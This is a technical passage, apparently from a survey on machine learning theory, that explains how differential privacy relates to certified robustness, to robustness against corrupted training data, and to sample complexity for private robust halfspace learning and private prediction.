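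Hiding the stored records and answering only queries does not solve this. On the six points, the nearest-neighbour rule has the same boundary as the halfway threshold. Replacing the example at 4 with one at 5 moves that boundary from 5.5 to 6, so a single query at 5.8 distinguishes the two training sets with certainty.

### From differential privacy to a certificate

Differential privacy can still produce test-time robustness if we apply its definition to the test input instead of the training set. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two images count as neighbours if they differ by at most r in a chosen norm. The paper's method, PixelDP, adds random noise inside the network so that the network's scores satisfy the privacy inequality for all neighbouring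 images.

Let A_k(x) be the random score between 0 and 1 that the network gives label k. The average of such a score is the area under the curve P[A_k(x) > t] for t from 0 to 1. The privacy inequality holds for each of these events, so adding them up gives

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(z)] + δ

for every z within distance r of x. The same inequality holds with x and z exchanged.

PixelDP predicts the label with the highest average score. If the best label has average score s₁ at x and the next best has s₂, then at z the best label's average is at least (s₁ − δ)/e^ε, and every other label's is at most e^ε·s₂ + δ. The prediction cannot change if the first number exceeds the second, which means

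s₁ > e^(2ε)·s₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For example, let s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The best label's average is at least 0.79/1.65 ≈ 0.48 at any neighbouring image, and no other label's average exceeds 1.65 × 0.2 + 0.01 ≈ 0.34, so the certificate holds. It would not hold with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, because the right-hand side would be about 0.84, which is greater than 0.6.

To find the radius, we need to know how much privacy the noise provides. For a Euclidean adversary and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the pixels, a standard result guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy when ε is at most 1 and

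σ = (r/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives r ≈ 0.16σ. We can choose ε and δ after seeing the scores. The best choice here, ε ≈ 0.6 and δ ≈ 0.048, raises the radius to 0.235σ.

The inequality already subtracts the most that δ can contribute, so the certificate has no failure probability of its own, even though researchers often describe δ as one. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the network's average scores from repeated runs. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 runs per image to certify a prediction, which made certification 42 times slower than a single run.

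The noise can also be added at an early layer, because post-processing by the rest of the network preserves the guarantee. For the large ImageNet photographs, the team added noise to a small separate network placed in front of an existing classifier. This gave 60% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and lowered standard accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

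PixelDP does not protect the training data. Its training algorithm is not differentially private, and the stored parameters may reveal a lot about individual examples. PixelDP does not keep the query private either, because averaging hundreds of noisy runs removes most of the noise.

### How randomised smoothing improved the radius

The privacy calculation underestimates how robust the averaged classifier is. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest Euclidean radius that the label probabilities under Gaussian noise can guarantee, which is the (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)) already given for randomised smoothing. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this radius is 0.84σ, more than three times the 0.235σ from the privacy argument.

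The proof for two labels looks for the worst classifier consistent with what we know. Suppose that a classifier gives noisy copies of x the label +1 with probability P₁, and that the adversary moves x by a distance r. Among all classifiers with this probability at x, the one most affected by the move is a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to it. Its probability of answering +1 falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P₁) − r/σ),

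which stays above 1/2 exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(P₁). With P₁ = 0.8 and r = 0.5σ, the probability is still at least 63%. No larger radius is possible without further information, because the classifier might really be that halfspace.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured how the noise level affects certified accuracy at different radii.

| Euclidean radius r | Certified accuracy with σ = 0.50 | Certified accuracy with σ = 1.00 |
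|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. With σ = 0.25, standard accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at r = 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 0.50, the method certified no images at r = 2.0, because a limited number of noisy runs cannot show that P₁ is close enough to 1. Later in 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* kept the same certificate but improved the results by adversarially training the underlying network.

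Cohen and colleagues proved their radius without differential privacy, but it also follows from a full privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from the whole profile, and for Gaussian noise its condition reduces to the formula above. The earlier radius was smaller because it relied on a single pair (ε, δ) and an approximate formula for the noise.

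### Private learners tolerate some corrupted data

Privacy for training examples gives robustness to corrupted training data. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009), Dwork and Lei described the connection and used it to design private algorithms. One of their illustrations compares the mean with the median. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10 have a mean and median of 5.5. Replacing 10 with 1,000 raises the mean to 170.5 but doesn't change the median.

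To see why privacy helps, suppose a learner with δ = 0 gives a bad output with probability at most β on clean data. An adversary who changes one example can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^ε. After k changes it is at most

e^(kε)·β.

With ε = 0.1 and β = one in a million, 50 corrupted examples raise the limit to about 0.015%, and 100 raise it to 2.2%. With 10,000 examples, the learner therefore tolerates corruption of 1% of them. To tolerate 10% by this argument, it would need β well below e^(−100). Most private learners guarantee protection against only about 1/ε corrupted examples, while researchers in robust statistics usually want to tolerate a constant fraction of the data.

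### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

The median in the example above is robust but not private, since replacing 4 with 5 moves it from 5.5 to 6. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two general reasons why a robust estimator may not be private. Privacy has to hold for every dataset, whereas robustness guarantees assume that the uncorrupted data come from a suitable distribution. A private estimator also has to hide changes between ordinary values, not only the effect of outliers.

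Dwork and Lei's method, propose-test-release, proposes a limit on how much one example can affect the estimate, tests privately whether that limit holds for the data, and releases a noisy estimate only if the data pass. It applies widely, but its error can be about 1/ε times larger than necessary. Two groups independently found a better way to turn a robust estimator into a private one: Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*.

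In the version of Asi and colleagues, the learner gives every possible output t a distance, the smallest number of training examples we would have to change for the robust estimator to return t. It then draws t at random with probability proportional to

e^(−ε·distance(t)/2).

Changing one example changes every distance by at most 1. Each output's weight and the sum of all weights therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each output's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The result is differentially private with δ = 0.

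The draw is also accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs and ε = 0.1. The robust estimate has distance 0 and weight 1, while an output at distance 300 has weight e^(−15), so the outputs at distance 300 or more have a total probability of at most 1,000·e^(−15), or about 0.03%. The robust estimator would return any other output after fewer than 300 examples were changed. If the dataset has 30,000 examples and the estimator stays accurate when 1% of them are corrupt, the private output is accurate too.

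More parameters make the conversion more expensive because there are more outputs to choose from. For p parameters confined to a ball of radius R, the robust estimator has to tolerate about

2(p·ln(R/α + 1) + ln(1/β))/ε

corrupted examples, where α is the error we want, up to a constant factor. With R/α = 1,000, β = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about 276 examples for one parameter and about 14,000 for a hundred.

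With few parameters, the conversions from private to robust and from robust to private nearly match. Asi and colleagues prove that the lowest error of a private estimator is then about the same as that of an estimator that tolerates on the order of log(n)/ε corrupted examples. When the number of parameters, p, is large, the two conversions can differ by a factor of about p, though the resulting private estimators are still close to optimal for several standard problems.

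Estimating the mean of a p-dimensional Gaussian is one such problem. Hopkins and colleagues show that a private estimator with Euclidean error of order α needs a number of examples of order

p/α² + (p + log(1/β))/(αε) + p·log(R)/ε.

The first term is the number of samples needed for estimation without privacy, and the other two are the extra samples needed for privacy. With p = 100, α = ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the terms are roughly 10,000, 10,000 and 7,000, ignoring constants and β, so privacy nearly triples the number of samples needed. The general conversion can take exponential time, but the same paper gives polynomial-time versions for Gaussian distributions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the conversion to properties of the sample itself, such as its mean.

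### An apparent paradox about the cost

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, examine a puzzle about these conversions when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. When ε is at most about 1, halving it at most doubles the number of examples a private test needs, up to a constant factor. But a slight increase in the corrupted fraction can sharply increase the number a robust test needs. These two results seem incompatible if private and robust tests are equivalent.

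This is because the conversions match a privacy level ε to a corrupted fraction of about 1/(nε), which depends on the number of examples n as well as on ε. Suppose three possible outcomes have probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.002, 0.509 and 0.489 under the second. Ignoring constant factors, the requirements are as follows.

| Privacy level ε | Examples n for a private test | n·ε | Matching corrupted fraction |
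|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, adding examples lets a tester use a smaller ε, which gives more privacy, but n·ε stays the same, and so does the corresponding corrupted fraction. At about 10,000 examples, that fraction rises tenfold. A robust test therefore needs about 1,000 examples when corruption is well below 0.1%, and about 10,000 when it is clearly above 0.1%.

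The first outcome never occurs under the first distribution, so a thousand clean examples are usually enough to distinguish the second distribution from it. An adversary who controls slightly more than 0.2% of the data can remove every instance of that outcome. The tester then has to rely on the small difference between the other two probabilities, which takes about ten times as many examples.

Because the conversions lose constant factors, they can establish a jump in the number of examples needed only when the corrupted fraction grows by a large enough constant factor. Vallinayagam and colleagues analyse robust tests directly and prove that much smaller relative increases can also cause jumps. No general procedure can therefore make a robust test tolerate a 1% relative increase in corruption with only a constant factor more examples.

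### Why these results do not settle the test-time question

The conversions between privacy and robustness to corrupted data concern changes to the training set. They cannot limit the errors an adversary causes by altering queries to a fixed classifier. For example, reversing a halfspace's labels at rational points preserves privacy and standard accuracy, even if the training data are corrupt, but it lets an adversary fool the resulting classifier on almost every query.

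One adversary can change a few training examples arbitrarily, while the other can change every query, but only slightly. Protection against the second depends on how the classifier behaves near each query, for example on its margin. A learner can be private and still produce a classifier with enough margin, though it may need more examples to achieve both.

Certificates against backdoor attacks, which alter both the training data and the query, can combine the guarantees. Suppose randomness in training gives ε = 0.3 for the allowed changes to the training set, randomness at test time gives ε = 0.3 for the allowed changes to the query, and δ = 0 for both. Changing the training set and then the query gives a total ε of at most 0.6. By the earlier certificate, the prediction cannot change if the best label's average score is more than e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times that of any other label.

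*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines whole privacy profiles, which gives stronger certificates than adding the two values of ε. The average score is now also taken over the randomness in training, so estimating it directly takes many training runs. Releasing all the resulting classifiers would reveal more about the training data than releasing one.

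## How many examples does it take to be both robust and private?

Training a model to be both robust and private can take far more examples than training it to be only one of the two. Ghazi and colleagues proved this for halfspaces and almost completely determined the number of examples needed.

In this setting, every input lies within distance 1 of the origin in p dimensions, and the adversary can move it a limited Euclidean distance. Some halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin classifies every input with a margin of at least r, and the learner must output a predictor with a small robust error at radius 0.9r. The table gives the number of examples the learner needs when p is at least 1/r², up to constant and logarithmic factors, treating α, β and ε as constants.

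| Privacy | Accurate on unaltered inputs only | Robust at 0.9r, proper learner | Robust at 0.9r, improper learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/r² | 1/r² | 1/r² |
| Pure (δ = 0) | 1/r² | p | p |
| Approximate (δ well below 1/n) | 1/r² | √p/r | between 1/r² and √p/r |

With p = 10,000 and r = 0.1, robustness alone and privacy alone each require about 100 examples, up to constant factors. Achieving both requires about 10,000 under pure privacy, or about 1,000 for a proper learner under approximate privacy. If p were 100, which equals 1/r², every entry in the table would be about 100. Combining robustness and privacy therefore requires more examples than either alone only when the inputs have many more coordinates than 1/r².

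With a margin, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning of halfspaces does not depend on the dimension p. If the learner must be both robust and purely private, it needs on the order of p examples, as ordinary learning does in the worst case without a margin. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robustness alone increases worst-case bounds by at most a constant factor.

### Why privacy alone is cheap

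Nguyễn, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2019), in *Efficient Private Algorithms for Learning Large-Margin Halfspaces*, found private learners that need about 1/(αεr²) examples, compared with about 1/(αr²) without privacy. Their method first reduces each input from p coordinates to m, where m is about 1/r² up to a logarithmic factor, by multiplying it by a random matrix whose entries are all 1/√m or −1/√m. With high probability, this barely changes the length of any given input or its margin. The method then learns a halfspace privately from the vectors with m coordinates, so the original dimension p no longer matters.

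The resulting classifier can be accurate but fragile. The matrix preserves the lengths of the training inputs because it does not depend on them, but an adversary can choose a change after seeing the matrix. With p = 10,000 and m = 100, each row of the matrix has length √(p/m) = 10, so the projection can stretch a change of length 0.09 in the right direction to 0.9. The margin after projection is only about 0.1, so the classifier may be robust only to changes of length up to about 0.01 in the original space.

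Ghazi and colleagues also proved that private learning needs at least on the order of 1/(εr²) examples, even without robustness. Their argument uses 1/r² perpendicular axes, each with a random sign. The inputs are the two points on each axis at distance 1 from the origin, and the axis's sign determines which of them is labeled +1. A halfspace that weights every axis equally, with the correct signs, has margin r. To learn one sign privately, the learner needs about 1/ε examples from that axis, because fewer examples can hardly affect its output. For r = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that means about 10 examples for each of 100 axes, or 1,000 examples. Nguyễn and colleagues had proved a similar bound only for proper learners with pure privacy. The bound from Ghazi and colleagues also covers improper learners and approximate privacy with a small enough δ.

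### A lower bound for pure privacy

The proof that pure privacy and robustness together require on the order of p examples uses a packing argument. It constructs many learning problems, no two of which share an acceptable predictor, then shows that a private learner with a small sample cannot tell so many problems apart.

Ghazi and colleagues give each of K problems its own direction, a vector w_i of length 1. The directions are nearly perpendicular, with the dot product of any two between −0.01 and 0.01, and K can be exponential in p. In problem i, an example is either the point 1.01r·w_i with the label +1 or its mirror image −1.01r·w_i with the label −1, each with probability 1/2. The halfspace with weight vector w_i classifies both correctly with margin 1.01r.

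A predictor is acceptable for a problem if its robust error at radius 0.9r is below 1/2. Since each example has probability 1/2, an acceptable predictor makes no robust errors. A predictor acceptable for problem i must output +1 everywhere within distance 0.9r of 1.01r·w_i, and one acceptable for another problem j must output −1 everywhere within distance 0.9r of −1.01r·w_j. These two balls overlap, because the midpoint between their centres is about 0.72r from each. No predictor can give the midpoint both labels, so none is acceptable for both problems.

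Now consider a private learner that outputs an acceptable predictor with probability at least 1 − β from n examples. Fix any dataset S₀ of n examples. If we start with a sample from problem i and replace its examples one at a time until it becomes S₀, each replacement changes the probability of an acceptable output by a factor of at most e^ε. Given S₀, the learner must therefore output a predictor acceptable for problem i with probability at least

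(1 − β)e^(−εn).

The same holds for all K problems. Since no predictor is acceptable for two of them, these K probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives

n ≥ (ln K + ln(1 − β))/ε.

Because ln K is proportional to p, the bound is of order p/ε.

We can calculate a specific number of examples by allowing directions that aren't exactly perpendicular. Even if two directions have a dot product of 1/2, the midpoint is only about 0.87r from each centre, so the argument still works. Two vectors whose coordinates are each 1/√p or −1/√p at random have a dot product above 1/2 with probability at most e^(−p/8), so K can be at least e^(p/16). With p = 10,000, ln K is 625, so the learner needs about 625 examples for ε = 1 and 6,250 for ε = 0.1. These numbers do not depend on r. They also apply to improper learners, because the proof does not require the predictor to be a halfspace.

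### Why the proof needs robustness

If the learner needs only ordinary accuracy, the K problems no longer conflict. An acceptable predictor for problem i has to label only two points correctly, and one predictor can label all 2K points correctly. A learner could output that predictor without looking at any data.

Halfspaces alone show the same difference. A weight vector has perfect standard accuracy on problem i whenever its dot product with w_i is positive, which is true of half of all directions. A unit weight vector is robust at 0.9r only if that dot product is at least 0.9/1.01 ≈ 0.89. In 10,000 dimensions, fewer than one in 10^3,400 directions meet that condition. A private learner has to find one of these directions without depending much on any single example.

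Proper learners still need many examples under a much weaker robustness requirement. Suppose the halfspace has to be robust only at radius r/2. Its weight vector then needs a dot product of at least about 0.495 with w_i, and a vector of length 1 can achieve this for at most four nearly perpendicular directions. The K probabilities now add up to at most 4 instead of 1, which lowers the bound on n by only (ln 4)/ε, or about 1.4/ε.

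### A lower bound for approximate privacy

The packing argument fails when δ is positive because it depends on extremely small probabilities. With n = 100 and ε = 1, pure privacy forces each probability to be at least about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44), but approximate privacy with δ = 10^(−5) allows each to be zero.

Ghazi and colleagues instead show that a robust private halfspace could be used to estimate averages privately. Suppose each example has p coordinates, each equal to 1/√p or −1/√p, so that the example has length 1. Each coordinate has its own hidden probability of being positive, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. Let μ be the vector of the resulting averages, whose length is typically about 0.58. In the simplest version, all examples have the label +1.

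Without a privacy requirement, a single example x₁ is enough to learn a halfspace with a substantial margin. If x₁ is used as the weight vector, its dot product with a typical new example is about 1/3. But its dot product with itself is 1, so anyone who knows x₁ can recognise it in the output.

A private learner could average n examples and add noise. Replacing one example moves the average by at most 2/n, so noise of order 1/(nε) in each coordinate is enough to hide the replacement, up to a factor that depends on δ. Over p coordinates, the noise vector has length of order √p/(nε). This noise obscures μ unless n is at least of order √p/ε, which is 100 for p = 10,000 and ε = 1.

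No private proper learner can do much better. A 2017 theorem by Steinke and Ullman implies that a private algorithm with ε = 1 and far fewer than √p examples cannot produce a vector of length at most 1 that has a substantial dot product with μ on average. But the weight vector of an accurate halfspace with a large margin must have a substantial dot product with μ, because μ is the average of the examples it classifies, so a proper learner needs on the order of √p examples. To satisfy the margin assumption, Ghazi and colleagues also exclude the few examples whose dot product with μ is too small.

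For smaller margins, they combine many copies of this problem. They divide the coordinates into about 1/r² blocks, each with its own hidden averages, and every example is zero outside one randomly chosen block. A halfspace that solves all the blocks has to spread its weight among them, which reduces the margin to order r. With r = 0.1 and p = 10,000, there are 100 blocks of 100 coordinates. The learner has to solve most of them, and each takes about √100 = 10 examples, so it needs about 1,000 altogether. In general, 1/r² blocks with r²p coordinates each require

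(1/r²)·√(r²p) = √p/r

examples. The result lacks the expected factor of 1/ε because Steinke and Ullman proved their theorem only for ε = 1.

This proof covers only proper learners. When every label is +1, an improper learner can predict +1 for every input. Adding mirror images with the label −1 rules out that strategy, but the proof still relies on extracting an estimate of μ from the weight vector, and an improper predictor need not have a weight vector.

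### Drawing a halfspace at random

For pure privacy, Ghazi and colleagues match the lower bound with the exponential mechanism, the kind of weighted random draw that Asi and colleagues used to make robust estimators private. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) describes this method as a private counterpart of empirical risk minimisation.

Here the learner counts, for every weight vector of length 1, how many training examples it fails to classify with margin 0.95r. It then draws a weight vector with probability density proportional to

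e^(−ε·count/2).

One training example changes every count by at most 1, which makes the draw differentially private with δ = 0.

The draw is accurate if good weight vectors are not too rare. Let w* be the halfspace with margin r, and take a random weight vector whose dot product with w* is at least 0.99. The rest of the vector has length at most about 0.14 and points in a random direction perpendicular to w*. With p = 10,000, it changes a typical score by only about 0.0014. If r = 0.1, the part along w* contributes at least 0.099 to each example's margin, so on average the vector has the required margin of 0.095 on more than 99% of the training examples.

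Such vectors make up an exponentially small share of all directions, about e^(−19,600) in this case. A vector that fails on at least 5% of the examples has a relative weight of at most e^(−0.025εn). With ε = 1, the good vectors outweigh the bad ones once n exceeds roughly 800,000. This number grows in proportion to p, but the constant factor is large, and the estimate is far above the lower bound of 625 examples.

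A margin of 0.95r on most training examples gives robustness at 0.9r on new inputs when n is also at least of order 1/(α²r²). An earlier analysis of the exponential mechanism used a grid of directions with spacing proportional to r and needed about log(1/r) times as many examples.

### A private perceptron

For approximate privacy, the learner can be a noisy version of the perceptron. This private batch perceptron starts with a weight vector of zero and repeats the following steps:

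1. It draws a random batch, including each training example with a probability of order r.
2. It finds the examples in the batch that the current weight vector, scaled to length 1, fails to classify with margin 0.95r.
3. It adds random noise to the number of such examples. If the result is below 0.3α times the expected batch size, it outputs the scaled weight vector and stops.
4. Otherwise, it adds yx to the weight vector for each of these examples, then adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate.

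To see why it stops, suppose first that there is no noise and that m examples fail in every round. Each of them increases the dot product of the weight vector with w* by at least r. Once the weight vector is longer than 50m/r, each failed example increases its length by at most 0.96r. The dot product can never exceed the length, so after i rounds

r·m·i ≤ 50m/r + 0.96r·m·i.

This limits i to 1,250/r², which is of order 1/r², as for the ordinary perceptron.

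The Gaussian noise has a total length of order √p. To keep it from undoing this progress, the number of failed examples in a batch has to be somewhat larger than both √p and 1/r. Since a batch contains only a fraction r of the data, the learner needs about

(√p + 1/r)/r

examples, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/ε. With p = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the batches contain about 100 examples, and the whole dataset contains about 1,000.

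Random batches also reduce the privacy loss. An example is in a given round with a probability of only about r, so each round adds a privacy loss of about rε. Over many rounds with added noise, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 1/r² rounds it is about (1/r)·rε = ε.

The private batch perceptron needs about as many examples as an existing general method for private optimisation, but takes about np/r computation steps rather than on the order of n²p. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, that is 100 times fewer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

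### Handwritten digits

Ghazi and colleagues tested the private batch perceptron on MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. They trained one halfspace for each digit, passed through the data once, and repeated each experiment 20 times. In the main accuracy tests, they set the privacy parameter δ to 10^(−5) for MNIST and 10^(−4) for USPS. For comparison, they trained convolutional networks for 60 epochs with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which limits each example's influence on an update and adds noise.

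| Dataset | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | similar | network's accuracy falls much faster |
| MNIST | 1 and 2 | network clearly better | halfspaces overtake it at larger radii |
| USPS | 0.5 | similar | network's accuracy falls much faster |
| USPS | 1 | network better | halfspaces overtake it at larger radii |
| USPS | 2 | not stated separately | network slightly better at most radii |

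The robust accuracy of the halfspaces is exact, because the margin formula gives the safe radius for each image. For the networks, projected gradient descent gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack would not shrink the halfspaces' leads, but it might erase the network's small lead on USPS at ε = 2.

In another experiment, the learner first transformed the images with random features that approximate a Gaussian kernel, so that its decision boundaries could curve. This improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially on MNIST. However, the learner's certified accuracy quickly fell below the network's measured accuracy as the radius grew. The certificate for these classifiers is not exact, so they may be more robust than it shows.

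These experiments show that halfspaces can be both private and fairly robust on simple images. They do not vary the size of the training set, so they do not test how many examples are needed for both. The networks were also trained with an ordinary private method, without adversarial examples.

### The gap for improper learners

Under approximate privacy, an improper robust learner needs at least on the order of 1/r² examples, and on the order of √p/r are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For r = 0.1, the lower bound is 100 for any p, while the upper bound is 1,000 when p = 10,000 and 10,000 when p is a million. Ghazi and colleagues left this gap open in 2021, and no later result appears to have narrowed it. They also left open the question for other norms, in particular for an adversary who can change every coordinate by up to r.

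One way to avoid the dependence on p is to weaken the privacy guarantee. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, protect each attribute of a person's record separately, with a parameter ε₀ that limits the effect of changing a single attribute. For inputs whose coordinates are each 1 or −1, they give a robust halfspace learner that needs about

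1/(ε₀²α²r⁴) + log(1/r)/(ε₀²αr)

examples. With r = 0.1 and the other parameters constant, the leading term is of order 10,000 for any number of coordinates, so this learner needs fewer examples than one with pure privacy only when p is well above 10,000. The guarantee for a whole record is much weaker. If all p attributes can change together, the privacy parameter can grow to pε₀, which for a million attributes and ε₀ = 0.1 is 100,000 and gives no meaningful protection.

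*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) examines how private training affects robustness, but does not count examples. It gives upper bounds on the training loss of logistic regression, a method for learning linear classifiers. Privacy adds terms proportional to pσ² to the bounds, where σ measures the noise, and an attack effectively reduces the margin by its radius. These two changes hardly interact in the formula. This does not contradict the separation proved for halfspaces, because the paper does not claim that its bounds are tight.

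Private training can even produce a particularly robust linear classifier when there is little to learn. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) analyses a classifier whose weights are all fixed at 1, so only the offset is learned from the data. If the private offset is small enough, no other linear classifier is more robust at a certain attack radius. The lower bounds above do not apply because the learner has to find only one number, not a direction in p dimensions.

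### Beyond halfspaces

For any finite class H and any perturbation sets, the exponential mechanism gives a learner that is both robust and private. The learner counts each classifier's robust errors on the training set and favours classifiers with fewer. With probability at least 1 − β, the one it draws has at most

(2/ε)·ln(|H|/β)

more robust errors on the training set than the best one, where |H| is the number of classifiers. For 1,000 classifiers, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is about 198 extra errors, or less than 1% of 20,000 examples. In the realizable case, the order of (ln|H| + ln(1/β))/(αε) examples is enough for a robust error of at most α when ε is at most 1.

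This can be far more than the order of d/α examples that robust learning needs without privacy. For instance, a class of a billion thresholds on a line has d = 1, but ln|H| is about 21. Researchers don't yet know how much of the difference is unavoidable, even for private learning without robustness. In *Invited Open Problem*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) ask how many examples private learning needs in general.

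For approximate privacy, the best general bounds use the Littlestone dimension ℓ, the number of mistakes the best online learner makes in the worst case when some classifier in H is always right. In October 2026, Moran and Yan reduced the upper bound's dependence on ℓ from about ℓ⁵ to ℓ log ℓ. For ℓ = 10, ignoring other factors, this is a drop from 100,000 to about 23. The general lower bound is only of order d + log* ℓ, where log* ℓ is the number of times we must take the logarithm, starting from ℓ, to get down to 1. Since log* ℓ is at most 5 for every ℓ up to 10^19,000, the gap between the bounds can be very wide.

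A similar gap remains for halfspaces when inputs lie on a finite grid instead of having a margin. According to *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026), if each coordinate can take L values, approximate private learning needs at least on the order of p + log* L examples, and proper learners need at least on the order of p·log* L. The known upper bounds grow substantially faster with p.

Learning is easier when the inputs are Gaussian. For this case, *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) gives private agnostic learners whose number of examples grows with the same power of p as for the corresponding non-private learners. Its guarantees, like the general bounds of Moran and Yan, concern accuracy on unaltered inputs.

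## Can a predictor stay accurate when some of its queries are hostile?

A private learner that releases a classifier must protect every training example across all the answers the classifier could give. A system that keeps its classifier secret and only answers queries reveals much less, so it may need much less training data. But to run indefinitely, it has to learn from the queries it receives, which lets anyone who sends queries interfere with it.

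### A simple class that private learners cannot learn

Thresholds on a line are easy to learn without privacy, however many inputs are possible. Learning them privately takes on the order of log N examples under pure privacy and log* N under approximate privacy, where N is the number of possible inputs. Both grow without limit, so no finite number of examples is enough to learn thresholds privately on the whole real line. The requirement is modest on a computer with 64-bit numbers, where the base-2 logarithm of N is 64 and log* N is only 5.

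Moran and Yan recount that learning under approximate privacy is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension ℓ is finite. This dimension is infinite for thresholds on the real line, because an opponent can keep asking about the midpoint of the interval that might still contain the threshold. Whatever the learner predicts, some threshold in that interval makes the prediction wrong.

In October, *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) proved that the number of examples needed also adds up when a class contains several such problems. For example, an axis-aligned rectangle labels a point +1 exactly when each of the point's p coordinates lies in a given interval. If each coordinate can take N values, approximate private learning of these rectangles needs at least on the order of p·log* N examples, whereas the earlier lower bound was p + log* N. With p = 10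 and 64-bit coordinates, the bound rises from 15 to 50, ignoring constants.

The proof places many threshold problems in separate parts of the input space so that, for any combination of thresholds, one rectangle solves them all. A private learner for rectangles, restricted to one part, is also a private learner for the threshold problem there, so it needs enough examples from every part. The same bound holds for halfspaces on a grid, where researchers had proved it only for proper learners. Dharangutte and Sanyal also construct classes with equal VC dimensions and equal Littlestone dimensions that need different numbers of examples, so no formula based on those two dimensions alone can give the right number for every class, even up to logarithmic factors.

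### Answering queries without releasing the classifier

Keeping a model secret does not by itself protect its training data. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, cite attacks that revealed whether a particular record was in the training data using only queries to prediction services from Amazon and Google. Dwork and Feldman therefore require the answers to queries to be differentially private.

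To answer one query, the general method splits the training data into k parts and trains an ordinary classifier on each. The classifiers vote on the label, and the exponential mechanism picks one, favouring the label with more votes. One training example can change only one of the k votes. With ε = 0.5, the majority label wins an 80 to 20 vote with odds of about three million to one, while a 50 to 50 vote leaves both labels equally likely.

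Each part needs about d/α examples, and about 1/ε parts are enough, up to logarithmic factors. One private answer therefore needs on the order of d/(αε) examples in the realizable case, and Dwork and Feldman prove that no method can do better. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) shows that on the order of d/(αε) + d/α² examples are enough in the agnostic case, which is also close to the best possible.

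These numbers do not depend on N, so the barrier for thresholds no longer applies. Dwork and Feldman also give a method specifically for thresholds. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for the label +1 and goes through the training examples to the left of the query, from left to right. It multiplies the probability by about e^ε for each example labelled +1 and divides it by the same factor for each example labelled −1, always keeping it between α and 1 − α. With α = ε = 0.1, 3,595 examples keep the expected error to at most about 11%, however many inputs are possible.

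Answering many queries is difficult because each answer reveals a little more about the training data. Under the standard rules for combining private answers, answering T queries requires about √T times as many training examples as answering one, so a million queries require about a thousand times as many.

### A predictor that never stops

A system that answers unlimited queries using only its original training data has no advantage over a private learner. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, prove this by turning such a system into a private learner. They send it random queries until every possible input has come up, then build a classifier from the recorded answers. The answers are private as a whole, so the classifier is too, and it is nearly as accurate as the system. All the lower bounds for private learning, including those of October 2026, therefore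 apply to the system.

An everlasting predictor needs a further source of information, and Naor and colleagues use the queries. If these come from the same distribution D as the training data, they are fresh examples that lack only labels. The predictor works in rounds:

1. It splits its n labelled examples into k parts of about d/α examples each, so k is about αn/d.
2. It trains an ordinary classifier on each part.
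3. It answers queries by a noisy majority vote of the k classifiers.
4. It relabels the answered queries with a single classifier from H that fits the old data well, because the votes may not match any one classifier.
5. It uses a random selection of these queries as the next training set, halves the allowed error and failure probability, and starts again.

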